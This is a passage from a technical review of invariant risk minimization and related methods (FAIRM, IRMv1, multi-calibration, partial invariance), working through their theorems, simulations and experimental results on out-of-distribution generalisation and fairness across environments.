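R_e(f) = E_e[y²] − 2·E_e[ f(x)·y ] + E_e[ f(x)² ]

For any predictor built on an accepted representation, the last two terms are the same in every environment. So R_e(f) − E_e[y²], the negative reward, is also the same, which means the predictor improves on always predicting zero by the same amount in every environment. The risks still differ by the difference in E_e[y²]. Suppose y = x + noise in two clinics, where x has variance 1 in both and the noise has variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. FAIRM predicts y by x, which lowers the risk from 2 to 1 in the first clinic and from 5 to 4 in the second.

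E_e[y²] is the only term in the risk that depends on the environment, so the classifier with the lowest risk in one environment has the lowest risk in all of them. If the permitted class contains the true average outcome given Φ, this classifier's scores are calibrated in every environment.

The same formula gives FAIRM a safeguard that IRM lacks. Kamath and colleagues built a family of environments in which 0.3·x1 and 0.3·x2 are both calibrated everywhere, but no rule that uses both inputs is. The input x2 is zero more often in some environments than in others. With loss measured as half the squared error, 0.3·x1 always has a loss of 0.47, while the loss of 0.3·x2 ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If x2 is seldom zero in the training environments, IRM selects 0.3·x2, even though its worst-case loss over the whole family is higher. FAIRM excludes x2 because its variance changes across environments,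 and selects 0.3·x1.

This safeguard can increase risk, because FAIRM discards an input whenever its variance shifts, even if its relation to the outcome is stable. In the earlier two-noise example, x has variance 4 in one environment and 1 in the other, so FAIRM discards x and predicts zero. The risks rise from 1 and 4 to 5 in both environments, which is levelling down. In the standard IRM example with one cause and one effect, the variances of both inputs change with σ², so no linear combination of them passes. FAIRM again predicts zero, although IRM was designed to find the rule "predict y by x1".

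### Guarantees and experiments for FAIRM

FAIRM's guarantees for unseen environments require a diversity condition, under which any representation that violates one of the two equalities anywhere in E_all must also do so between some pair of training environments. Li and Zhang call this a dissimilarity criterion because it is more likely to hold when the training environments differ a lot. If it holds, FAIRM finds the same predictor as it would with access to every environment (their Proposition 2), but nobody can check whether it holds from training data alone.

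Proposition 3 compares worst risks over a class of problems that satisfy the diversity condition. In this class, ρ bounds the mean squared gap between the true function in any environment and FAIRM's prediction. The worst risks of ERM and worst-case training each exceed that of FAIRM by at least a constant times ρ. The comparison uses each method's worst risk over the whole class and leaves the constant unspecified, so it does not imply that FAIRM has the lower risk on a particular dataset.

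By Proposition 4, FAIRM is calibrated in every environment, meaning that its average error at any score v is zero. For ERM and worst-case training, this error can be at least a constant times v. A method that only requires E[y | Φ] to be the same in all environments, as IRM does, also has zero error, so FAIRM's additional condition on variances helps with the worst risk but not with calibration.

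Li and Zhang tested the linear version on simulated data with 400 inputs and 100 examples per environment. Ten inputs affected the outcome, and five others were spurious, each containing a multiple of the outcome that changed across environments. As the number of training environments rose from 4 to 12, FAIRM's largest error over all environments, including three unseen ones, approached that of a regression without the spurious inputs. ERM and worst-case training had larger errors. The simulations measured calibration only by the average error in each environment, which is a weak test because overprediction at high scores can cancel underprediction at low ones. All the non-spurious inputs had the same distribution in every environment, so the simulations could not show how much rejecting inputs whose variance shifts would hurt prediction.

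The image experiments used MNIST digits with a frame whose brightness agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment. In the other environment, it agreed 60% of the time when the task was to tell 1 from 7, and 40% when it was to tell 0 from 6. The table gives classification errors, in per cent, at three levels of agreement in the test data.

| Task | Method | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
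| 1 or 7 | FAIRM | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| 1 or 7 | ERM | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| 1 or 7 | Worst-case training | 1.11 | 1.66 | 2.36 |
| 1 or 7 | No access to the frame | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 0 or 6 | FAIRM | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0 or 6 | ERM | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| 0 or 6 | Worst-case training | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 0 or 6 | No access to the frame | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For the digits 1 and 7, FAIRM's advantage over ERM is at most 0.05 percentage points. For 0 and 6, where the frame's correlation with the label has opposite signs in the two training environments, FAIRM removes the frame completely. Its error is 0.26 points higher than ERM's where the frame is still helpful and 0.21 points lower where the frame is misleading. All the differences are probably so small because these digits are easy to tell apart without the frame.

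### Too few environments

A score can be calibrated in every training environment and still rely entirely on spurious features. Suppose a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two spurious features each equal a multiple of y plus noise of variance 1. The multiples are 1 and 3 in the first environment and 3 and 1 in the second. Neither feature alone has a stable relation to y, but their sum does, because it equals 4y plus noise of variance 2 in both environments. A classifier that follows the sign of the sum is wrong 0.2% of the time in training. In a new environment with multiples −3 and 1, it is wrong 92% of the time.

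This is a small case of a theorem by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assume that the observed data are a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features and that each environment supplies unlimited data. If there are more environments than spurious features, then apart from degenerate cases every useful solution of the IRM problem ignores the spurious features. Otherwise, some solution that uses them generally has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so it ranks higher under the IRM objective. This happens because each environment imposes one equation on the weights of the spurious features, and with at least as many weights as equations, some combination of weights always looks stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, if the spurious features are informative enough, a solution that uses only these features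 can have a lower error rate than the invariant predictor.

A photograph has an unknown number of spurious features, probably far more than a typical dataset has environments. For non-linear mixtures, which are harder still, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features in the regions where nearly all the training examples lie and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows, so the penalty hardly distinguishes it from the invariant predictor. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it matches ERM on almost every example, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but not that training will find them. The same construction works against REx.

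### Why IRMv1 can miss calibration

Even with enough environments, IRMv1 can fail because it tests a weaker condition than IRM. Under squared error, the gradient in environment e is zero if

E_e[ (f(x) − y) · f(x) ] = 0

Calibration requires the error to average zero at each score, whereas this equation only requires the errors, weighted by the score, to cancel across all scores.

Kamath and colleagues found a case where this matters in a simplified version of Coloured MNIST. The label is +1 or −1. The input x1, which stands for shape, differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The input x2, which stands for colour, differs from the label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The table gives half the squared error of each predictor.

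| Predictor | x2 wrong 20% | x2 wrong 25% | x2 wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Here the penalty makes the predictor rely more on colour than ERM does. The IRMv1 solution gives a score of 0.96 when both inputs point to +1 and 0.29 when x1 points to +1 and x2 to −1. Where the score is 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so the score is neither calibrated nor sufficient. Slight overprediction at 0.96 cancels the underprediction at 0.29, so the gradient is zero in both environments. In the test environment, the average label is 0 where the score is 0.96. More environments of the same kind don't help, because the cancellation is exact however often x2 is wrong. IRMv1 produces this solution whenever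 x2 is wrong less than about 28% of the time in each training environment.

Neural networks only partly reproduced the failure. On the matching version of Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, although the theory predicts it should do worse. On the original version, IRMv1 still beat ERM easily.

Finite data create the opposite problem. In a random sample, even a truly stable feature has slightly different correlations with the outcome in different environments. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the disagreement rates in three environments by at most 0.5 percentage points, only the predictor that is always zero satisfied the gradient condition exactly. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports this outcome in training. On a regression task where the best invariant predictor had a risk of 0.46, IRMv1 ended with a risk of 1.00 in both training and test. On three classification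 tasks it ended at 0.69, the loss from giving each label a probability of 50%.

Large networks can reduce the penalty to zero by memorising their training data. Zhao and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a common image network, has 11.4 million parameters, while CelebA, a collection of faces, has only 200,000 images. They therefore adjust weights on the training examples instead of penalising the network. An inner loop trains the network by ERM on the weighted examples, and an outer loop measures the IRMv1 penalty and changes the weights to lower it. Using only one weight per example leaves less room for overfitting. But the outer loop uses the IRMv1 gradient, so errors can still cancel across scores.

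### Multi-calibration as a training aim

Another approach is to train for multi-calibration directly. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, express calibration in an environment as a weighted condition on the pooled data:

E[ h(x, y) · (y − f(x)) | f(x) = s ] = 0 for every score s

If the weight h(x, y) is the probability density of an example in environment e divided by its density in the pooled data, the condition is that f is calibrated in e. The weight has to depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, because environments may differ in how the two are related. Wu and colleagues prove that meeting this condition for every environment is equivalent to the IRM constraint. If the condition holds only approximately, with a mean squared violation of at most α, then relabelling the scores cannot lower the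 risk in any of these environments by more than 2√α.

Their analysis also shows that each further environment in which the score must be calibrated can shrink the set of eligible predictors. E[y | x] always satisfies the condition when h depends only on the inputs. When h also depends on the outcome, E[y | x] may not satisfy it, and a rich enough set of weights rules out every predictor. For example, a calibrated score that also meets the condition with h(x, y) = y would have to predict every outcome exactly, which is impossible if there is any noise.

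MC-Pseudolabel, the training algorithm of Wu and colleagues, starts from an ERM model and sorts the examples by score. Within each score level, it regresses the outcome on the estimated probability that an example came from each environment. It then retrains the model on the fitted values and repeats the process until improvement stops. The final model can have a higher training risk than the ERM model.

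Wu and colleagues tested it on three real datasets, two of which had labelled environments. In one of these two, the task was to predict income from US census data, with occupations as environments. In the other, it was to estimate poverty from satellite images, with urban and rural areas as environments and different countries in the test set. They chose all settings by average performance on the training environments.

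| Method | Income: error (lower is better) | Poverty: correlation in the worse area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 | 0.48 |
| IRM | 0.466 | 0.38 |
| REx | 0.466 | 0.43 |
| Worst-case training | 0.481 | 0.38 |
| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| ERM trained on the test environments | 0.332 | 0.71 |

The improvement on income is clear. On poverty, the difference between MC-Pseudolabel and ERM is much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.07, and IRM did worse than ERM. The third dataset, on the power consumption of a merchant ship, had no labelled environments, so MC-Pseudolabel weighted examples by how badly an ordinary model predicted them. Its error was 1.61, compared with 1.92 for ERM, with standard errors of about 0.2. These results concern accuracy, so they support using calibration to lower OOD risk but do not show how well calibrated the scores were in the new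 environments.

Later work also presents multi-calibration as a way to make models more robust. According to *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), it improves accuracy when the subpopulations are weighted differently, which good calibration over the whole population does not guarantee. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes it as a correction to a finished model that can help the model adapt to new domains without retraining, if the domains are structurally related to the training data.

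### IRM in recent experiments

The most favourable recent results for IRM come from text classification. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They linked shortcut to label in three ways: the label generated the shortcut, a hidden common cause affected both, or selective sampling made them occur together. The link differed in strength between the two training environments and reversed direction in the test data.

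IRMv1 beat ERM on the test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. For book reviews with a label-generated shortcut, for example, IRMv1 lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 75.8% on data like the training data and raised it from 11.7% to 67.2% on the reversed test data. Lopez-Paz points out that, in general, a model of the true process can have a higher training error than one built on spurious correlations.

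The same researchers also used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in a collection of biographies. They resampled the texts so that gender matched the stereotype of the profession in 99% of the texts in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none of the test texts. Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

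These results do not contradict the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because there were two environments and essentially one shortcut, so environments outnumbered spurious features. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the language model frozen and trained only a linear layer on top, which left the network less capacity to satisfy the penalty by memorising the training data.

The benefit was smaller when the shortcut had meaning of its own. In film reviews, the researchers inserted one actor's name mostly into positive reviews and another's mostly into negative ones. A penalty weight of 10 raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. At a weight of 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% under ERM to 67.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.6% on the original reviews and to 70.4% overall.

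Results are less favourable in environments that were not constructed for the purpose. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 case study on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) in which IRM improved little on ERM. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which a variant of IRM that compresses the representation achieved consistent calibration across sources.

Part of the difficulty may be computational. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems with one useful combination of inputs and one spurious feature. Two environments are enough to expose the spurious feature, but it is hard to find the useful combination among the many that are stable but predict nothing, like a constant prediction that is calibrated in every environment. An exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of examples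 but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm for finding the useful combination would also solve a search problem that Zhou and colleagues assume is intractable.

They also find that the differences between environments matter more than their number. In a linear model where the label shifts the spurious features by different amounts in different environments, the data needed from each environment is inversely proportional to the number of environments and to the square of the gap between them. Doubling the gap therefore reduces the data needed per environment as much as quadrupling the number of environments.

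## Risk and fairness when environments barely overlap

When environments need different rules, a single predictor has to do badly in some of them. In *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (2021), Choraria and colleagues studied how this affects average risk and equality between environments. They proposed partial invariance, which groups similar environments and requires invariance only within each group. They report that grouping sometimes lowers average risk but reduces equality, and sometimes seems to improve both. In their simulation, the conflict between average risk and equality comes from using one classifier for environments that need several. Separate classifiers remove the conflict, but only if the user knows which environment each new example comes from.

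### Twenty-four shifted copies

The simulation has 24 environments, one input x and two classes. In environment 0, x is normally distributed with mean 1 for class 1 and mean 2 for class 2. Both means increase by δ from each environment to the next, so in environment i they are 1 + iδ and 2 + iδ. The spread σ is the same everywhere.

The classifier is a threshold t, which assigns inputs above t to class 2 and the rest to class 1. If the two classes are equally common, its error rate in environment i is

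R_i(t) = ½ · P(a class 1 input lies above t) + ½ · P(a class 2 input lies below t)

The best threshold for environment i lies halfway between its class means, at 1.5 + iδ. If σ is the standard deviation, this threshold makes almost no errors when σ = 0.1 and is wrong 31% of the time when σ = 1. (The paper calls σ the variance. A variance of 0.1 would give an error rate of 5.7%.)

Choraria and colleagues tried all four combinations of δ and σ, each set to 0.1 or 1. They divided the environments into 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 or 24 equal groups of neighbours and trained one threshold per group with the IRMv1 objective, using a penalty weight λ of 10, or zero for groups of one environment. They judged the results by the average and variance of the risk across the 24 environments.

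### One threshold or twenty-four

The table compares the best single threshold with a separate best threshold for each environment. The single threshold is in the middle of the range, where the average risk is lowest, except when δ = 1 and σ = 0.1. In that case, many thresholds are practically tied, and the table uses 1.5, the best threshold for environment 0.

| δ | σ | One threshold: average risk | One threshold: variance | Separate thresholds: average risk | Separate thresholds: variance |
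|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.292 | 0.049 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.344 | 0.0008 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.479 | about 0.01 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.479 | 0.002 | 0.309 | 0 |

The last column is zero because the environments are shifted copies of one another. The best threshold shifts with the classes, so its error rate is the same in every environment. With 24 thresholds, risk is therefore as low as possible and equal across environments for any δ and σ.

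The case with δ = 1 and σ = 0.1 is the most extreme. The threshold 1.5 separates the classes of environment 0 almost perfectly. In environment 1 the classes lie around 2 and 3, both above the threshold, so the classifier assigns every input to class 2 and is wrong half the time, as it is in the other 22 environments. The average risk is 23 × 0.5 / 24 = 0.479, and the variance is 0.5² × (1/24) × (23/24), or about 0.01. A threshold at infinity assigns every input to class 1, which gives a risk of 0.5 in every environment and a variance of zero.

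Perfect equality raises average risk by only two percentage points here, because the single threshold was almost useless to begin with. This equality is also pure levelling down. No threshold has a risk above 0.5 in any environment, so every finite threshold dominates the one at infinity.

The variance can also fall without any environment getting good predictions. Moving the threshold from 1.5 to 2 puts it where class 2 in environment 0 and class 1 in environment 1 both lie. Both environments then have a risk of 0.25, and the other 22 stay at 0.5. The average risk is still 0.479, but the variance halves to 0.005. By the study's measures, the threshold at 2 is as accurate as the one at 1.5 and fairer, even though the one at 1.5 gave almost perfect predictions in one environment.

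A more flexible classifier would not help. An input near 2 belongs to class 2 in environment 0 and to class 1 in environment 1, and the same conflict occurs near every whole number from 3 to 24. Of the 48 classes in the 24 environments, 46 share their position with the opposite class from a neighbouring environment. Any rule that uses only x gets half of these wrong on average, so its average risk is at least 23/48 = 0.479.

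### What grouping does to the two measures

Suppose each group uses the threshold with the lowest average risk across its environments, and each environment is evaluated at its group's threshold. At δ = 1, several thresholds have nearly the same average risk, and each group uses one that separates the classes in only one of its environments. The results below are for σ = 0.1.

| Groups | δ = 0.1: average risk | δ = 0.1: variance | δ = 1: average risk | δ = 1: variance |
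|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.049 | 0.479 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.016 | 0.458 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 0.438 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.417 | 0.035 |
| 6 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.375 | 0.047 |
| 12 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 24 | almost 0 | 0 | almost 0 | 0 |

With δ = 0.1, grouping improves both risk and fairness until neither can improve further. Six neighbouring environments have class 1 means between 1 and 1.5 and class 2 means between 2 and 2.5, so a single threshold of 1.75 works for all six.

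With δ = 1, each threshold works well for only one environment, so each added group lets one more environment be served well. The variance rises as more environments avoid the high risk that the others share, and it drops to zero only when every environment has its own threshold. With 12 groups, placing each threshold where two neighbours conflict would instead give a risk of 0.25 everywhere and zero variance. Someone who stopped at 12 groups could conclude that improving accuracy reduces fairness, although the 24th group removes this conflict.

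### The reported results

Choraria and colleagues found that for δ = 0.1, which they call high overlap, IRM with more groups had lower risk than IRM with a single group, but the risk was less equal across environments. When σ was 1, the reduction in risk was large relative to the loss of equality.

When overlap was low (δ = 1), both measures changed less. The paper calls the benefits of grouping "only marginal" and attributes this to dissimilar environments having little information in common. The exception was when classes were well separated (σ = 0.1), where grouping seemed to improve both risk and equality. The paper calls this result somewhat surprising and leaves it for further investigation.

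These findings are hard to reconcile with the calculation, in which separate thresholds should bring the largest improvement when δ = 1 and σ = 0.1, from 0.479 to almost zero, and should always leave the risks equal. The discrepancy may come from the scoring, because the paper's formulas for average risk and variance apply one threshold t to all 24 environments, and the paper does not explain how they extend to several thresholds.

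Scoring each of the 24 thresholds on all 24 environments and averaging the results gives an average risk of 0.31 and a variance of 0.05 when δ = σ = 0.1. The risk is lower and the equality worse than with a single threshold at infinity, which matches the reported trade-off. When δ = 1, this method gives an average risk of about 0.48 for any number of groups, which fits the small changes in both measures. But it does not explain how grouping could improve both measures when σ = 0.1. Scoring each environment only with its own threshold does explain that improvement.

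Neither scoring method fits all the reported results, so the trade-off curves are weak evidence about the downsides of grouping. The simulation shows that grouping can improve both measures, but the support for this comes more from the geometry of the environments than from the plotted results.

### Why the invariance penalty fails here

Choraria and colleagues chose λ = 10 because they considered it large enough for IRMv1 to mirror the true IRM objective. They acknowledge that no threshold except the one at infinity is best in all 24 environments at once. But that threshold has the highest possible risk in each environment, and it satisfies the IRM constraint only if the representation has already discarded x.

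For a threshold t, the natural IRMv1 penalty is the squared slope of each environment's risk as t changes. The error rate is steep where t passes through the middle of a class and flat where t is far from both classes. A slope of zero can therefore mean either that t is the best threshold for that environment or that t is so far from both classes that moving it slightly makes no difference.

When δ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the slope of the risk at the threshold 1.5 is almost zero in all 24 environments, because the threshold is optimal in the first and far from the data, relative to σ, in the others. The penalty is therefore close to zero, even though the risk is 0.5 in 23 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues assumed convex losses when they proved that the gradient condition identifies linear invariant predictors, but the error rate is not convex in the threshold.

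When δ = σ = 0.1, neighbouring classes lie so close together that any threshold in the middle of the range cuts through several of them. The squared slopes add up to about 14, so with a weight of 10 the penalty is 141. Moving the threshold outside the data avoids this penalty and raises the sum of the 24 risks only from 7 to 12. IRMv1 therefore selects a threshold that is useless for prediction, which explains the reported preference for equality over low risk.

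### Changing the groups or weakening the penalty

Reducing λ would be a simpler way to trade equality for accuracy. Choraria and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with δ = σ = 0.1, varying λ on a logarithmic scale for different numbers of groups. At high λ, each number of groups gave its own curve of risk against variance, and they compare these curves to ROC curves. A single group could reach similar trade-offs only at low λ, where the solution was no longer close to IRM.

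The geometry supports their view that λ gives less choice. With one threshold, raising λ from zero to about 0.6 moves the optimum towards one end of the range, but the average risk rises only from 0.29 to about 0.32 and the variance stays near 0.05. Just above 0.6, the optimum jumps outside the data, where the average risk is 0.5 and the variance is zero. Varying λ therefore gives few options between a threshold that serves roughly ten environments and one that serves none.

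Grouping can lower the average risk further than any choice of λ can with a single threshold. With δ = σ = 0.1, a single threshold never has an average risk below 0.29, while four groups reach 0.001 even at λ = 10, if each environment uses its own group's threshold. However, the grouped method gets each environment's group as an extra input. A fairer comparison would give the λ method the same information.

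The main argument of Choraria and colleagues for grouping is about spurious features, which the threshold simulation does not contain. They extend the earlier example with one cause and one effect of the outcome:

x1 and x2 = random noise with variance σ²

y = x1 + P·x2 + further noise with variance σ²

x3 = y + noise with variance 1

The noise level σ² varies between environments, as before, and P, the effect of x2, varies independently of it, taking one of three values. IRM applied across all environments keeps only x1, because x2 and x3 both have unstable relations to y.

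Predicting y from x1 alone is safe but less accurate. If P is 1, 2 or 3 and σ² is 10, the risks are 20, 50 and 100. Grouping the environments by P and applying IRM within each group gives the rule x1 + P·x2, whose risk is 10 for all three values of P. Reducing λ also makes the predictor use x2 again, but it then uses x3 as well, which makes the OOD risk unbounded.

Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), takes a more favourable view of adjusting λ. If the true relation is quadratic and the model is linear, the only invariant linear rule may be one that discards everything. The thesis presents the smooth trade-off that λ allows as an advantage of IRM, because a user with a limited model can accept limited invariance and keep more predictive power.

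Which view is right depends on which variables the relaxed penalty readmits. In the quadratic example, it may readmit a useful cause that the model fits imperfectly. In Choraria and colleagues' example, it readmits both a useful cause and a spurious effect, so grouping is clearly better if the groups are correct.

But grouping can also weaken invariance. IRM detects x3 because its relation to y changes with σ², so each group needs environments with different noise levels. If all members of a group had the same P and σ², x3 would look stable and IRM would use it. Choraria and colleagues suggest forming groups by minimising a distance between the environments' distributions, which could produce such groups. If the groups shrink to one environment each, the invariance constraint has no effect, and IRM becomes ordinary training that uses every spurious feature, as it does when λ is zero.

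### Overlap and conflict

The study calls its problem low overlap, a term that covers two different difficulties. With δ = 1, classes from neighbouring environments cover the same inputs but have opposite labels. This is concept drift, and it occurs because the environments overlap.

Increasing the shift to δ = 3 removes the conflict. With σ = 0.1, the inputs cluster around 1 and 2 in one environment, 4 and 5 in the next, then 7 and 8, and no two environments share a cluster. A single threshold still fails in 23 environments, but a flexible classifier could learn the label of every cluster and be right almost everywhere. It would have low average risk and equal risks across environments, without being told the environment, which can be inferred from x.

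In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) worked out when separate classifiers help in general. They define the benefit of splitting as the worse-off group's loss under the best shared classifier minus the worse-off group's loss under separate classifiers. The loss is the gap between the predicted and true probability of a label, so noise does not count, and the classifiers may be as flexible as necessary. They proved that splitting helps most when two groups have similar inputs but different labelling rules, and helps little when the inputs differ or the rules agree.

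With absolute error, their measure gives a benefit of about 0.25 for two neighbouring environments in the simulation with σ = 0.1 when δ = 1. The two environments disagree on the labels for half of each environment's inputs, and the best shared classifier gives those inputs a probability of 50%. At δ = 3 the benefit is almost zero. Splitting would help there only if the shared classifier had to be a threshold, which is too rigid to fit both environments.

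Choraria and colleagues anticipate the objection that thresholds are an artificial choice. They argue that in a realistic task, a network's learned features may overlap little between environments because of the data, limited capacity or failed training, and that a single shared classifier may then be inadequate. This is plausible, but more capacity or better training would fix some of these cases without resolving conflicting labels.

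Low overlap also weakens IRM in a way the simulation doesn't capture. If two environments share no feature values, every representation satisfies the IRM constraint, even one that relies on a spurious feature, because there are no shared values at which to compare the environments. Arjovsky's thesis makes this point and suggests two remedies. One is a penalty that forces the features of different environments into the same range, although too strong a penalty can destroy useful information when, for instance, cows are more common in one environment than in another. The other is to assume that the relationship between the features and the label has a simple form, such as a straight line, so that lines fitted to separate ranges can be compared.

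Overlap among training environments is different from overlap between training and future environments. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) requires every value of the invariant features in an unseen environment to occur in at least one training environment. The paper proves that without this condition, out-of-distribution generalisation is impossible for linear classification tasks. Training environments that don't overlap with one another can still satisfy the condition if together they cover all of those values.

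### Who knows the environment?

Choraria and colleagues assumed access to every environment of interest, so their simulation measures average risk over known environments and does not test the "robustness" in their title. If another environment were added at the end of the row, its nearest neighbour's threshold would be only 0.1 away from the best position and would make almost no errors when δ = σ = 0.1, but it would be wrong half the time when δ = 1. Knowing that the risks are equal in the first 24 environments does not help predict which of these will happen.

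In the study, "ERM" refers to 24 classifiers, each trained on one environment. Ordinary pooled training would instead give a single threshold, with an average risk of 0.292 at δ = σ = 0.1 and 0.479 at δ = 1. A low risk for "ERM" therefore reflects access to the environment's identity and is not evidence that pooled training beats invariant learning. In the extreme case, pooled training and IRMv1 could choose the same threshold.

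The most serious restriction is that, after training, the user needs to know which group a new example belongs to in order to choose the right threshold. Choraria and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to do this with real data. In an earlier abstract, they list unknown environment membership among the problems to solve, but they treat it as known in the experiments.

Sometimes the environment's identity is already known. A moderation system knows which forum a comment comes from, and Choraria and colleagues suggest that recognising the type of forum could help it judge whether a remark about a group is toxic. When the environments are demographic groups, Wang and colleagues note that using the identity can be illegal in hiring, while American credit law allows lenders to use an applicant's age under certain conditions. They also warn that, with limited data, a separate classifier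 for a small group may overfit and do worse than a shared one.

If the environment is unknown, a single example may not be enough to identify it. At δ = 1, an input of 2 could equally well come from class 2 of environment 0 or class 1 of environment 1. A program that guessed the environment from x and then applied the matching threshold would still be a rule based only on x, so its average risk could not fall below 0.479, and the 24 thresholds would have no advantage over one.

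A batch of unlabelled inputs from the same environment is much more useful. If the two classes are equally common, the average input in environment i is 1.5 + iδ, which is the best threshold. With σ = 0.1, a hundred inputs are enough to estimate it to within about 0.05, which is close enough to separate the classes. This also works in new environments, even at δ = 1. But if 80% of the inputs belonged to class 2, the average would be 0.3 too high.

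*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) develops a method of this kind that doesn't require a fixed class balance. The method splits the probability of a label into a rule that is the same in every environment and a quantity that varies between environments but can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. The paper's term "partial invariance" refers to this split and has nothing to do with groups of environments.

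For example, suppose a blood marker averages 10 in patients with an illness and 4 in patients without it, in every hospital. If the marker averages 7 among sixty-year-olds in a new hospital, half of them must have the illness, because 7 is halfway between 4 and 10. This estimate requires no labelled patients from the new hospital, and the rate of illness at a given age may differ from that in the training hospitals. The method still relies on an invariance assumption, that the marker's averages with and without the illness are the same in every environment. In simulations and on data from a physical optical system with controlled interventions, it consistently outperformed the standard and invariance-based methods that Goddard and Xiang compared it with. But they assume that the same range of inputs occurs in every environment, so the method offers no guarantee where the environments do not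 overlap.

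## Invariance within groups of similar environments

In *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023), Choraria and colleagues argue for grouping when the data contain spurious features, using two theorems and experiments on house prices, images and text. Grouping made IRM more accurate in most of the experiments. Much of the gain came from training on more relevant data, which usually helps ERM too.

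### A cause whose effect changes sign

The motivating example is a version of the earlier one in which the effect of x2 varied between environments. That effect, now called c, is +1 in some environments and −1 in others:

y = x1 + c·x2 + noise with variance σ²

As before, x1 and x2 are independent, each with variance σ², which also varies between environments, and x3 equals y plus noise with variance 1. IRM across all environments predicts y as x1, so its error includes c·x2 and its risk is 2σ². IRM within each group of environments with the same c predicts y as x1 + x2 in one group and x1 − x2 in the other. It still excludes x3, and its risk is σ² in both groups, half the risk of IRM across all environments.

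Pooled training also drops x2 when half the data comes from environments where its effect is positive and half from environments where it is negative. The two effects cancel, so a linear ERM rule gives x2 no weight and relies mostly on x3.

Grouping helps only if the user knows c in the new environment. Where c is −1, the rule x1 + x2 has a risk of 5σ², compared with 2σ² for x1 alone. A user who picks the right group with probability q has an average risk of (5 − 4q)·σ², which is below 2σ² only if q exceeds 75%. At exactly 75%, the compromise x1 ± x2/2, with the sign of the guessed group, would have a lower average risk than either, at 1.75σ².

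Unlabelled data from the new environment may reveal the sign. The inputs x1 and x2 look the same in both groups, but the covariance between x2 and x3 is +σ² in one and −σ² in the other. So x3 can identify the group even though it is unsafe as a predictor, provided it still responds to y in the new environment. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) suggests using unlabelled test inputs as side information about an environment, since they are widely available. The method of Goddard and Xiang also relies on effects of the outcome. For a label with L classes, it needs L − 1 effects that respond to the label and to their other causes in the same way in every environment, unless the user assumes a particular form for the label probabilities.

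### The model and the distance oracle

For their theory, Choraria and colleagues use m independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1:

y = w_1·x_1 + w_2(e)·x_2 + … + w_m(e)·x_m + noise

The weight w_1 is the same in every environment. Every other weight w_i(e) is drawn uniformly at random from a finite set A_i for each environment e. The size of A_i measures how unstable the input is. Two environments have the same weight with probability 1/2 if A_i contains two values, and 1/10 if it contains ten.

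Their Lemma 1 confirms that IRM keeps only x_1 in this model. The proof assumes that all the other true weights are zero in one training environment. Once x_1 has its correct weight, the gradient in that environment is zero only if the squares of the predictor's other weights sum to zero, so each of those weights must be zero.

Partial invariance has a narrower aim than IRM. It picks a reference environment and an unstable input x_i, and tries to minimise the average risk over environments that have the same weight on x_i as the reference. To find suitable training data, the theory assumes a "distance oracle", a hypothetical source of information about which environments are similar:

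ω(e) = 1 if the weights in e differ from the reference weights in at most δ places, and 0 otherwise

The group consists of the reference and all training environments with ω(e) = 1. Theorem 1 requires δ to be less than (m − 2)/2. If A_i has k values and the set for every other unstable input has more than αk values, with α > 1, then IRM on a group of N environments keeps x_i at its reference weight with probability at least

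( p/(p + 1) )^N, where p = α·(m − 1 − δ)/δ

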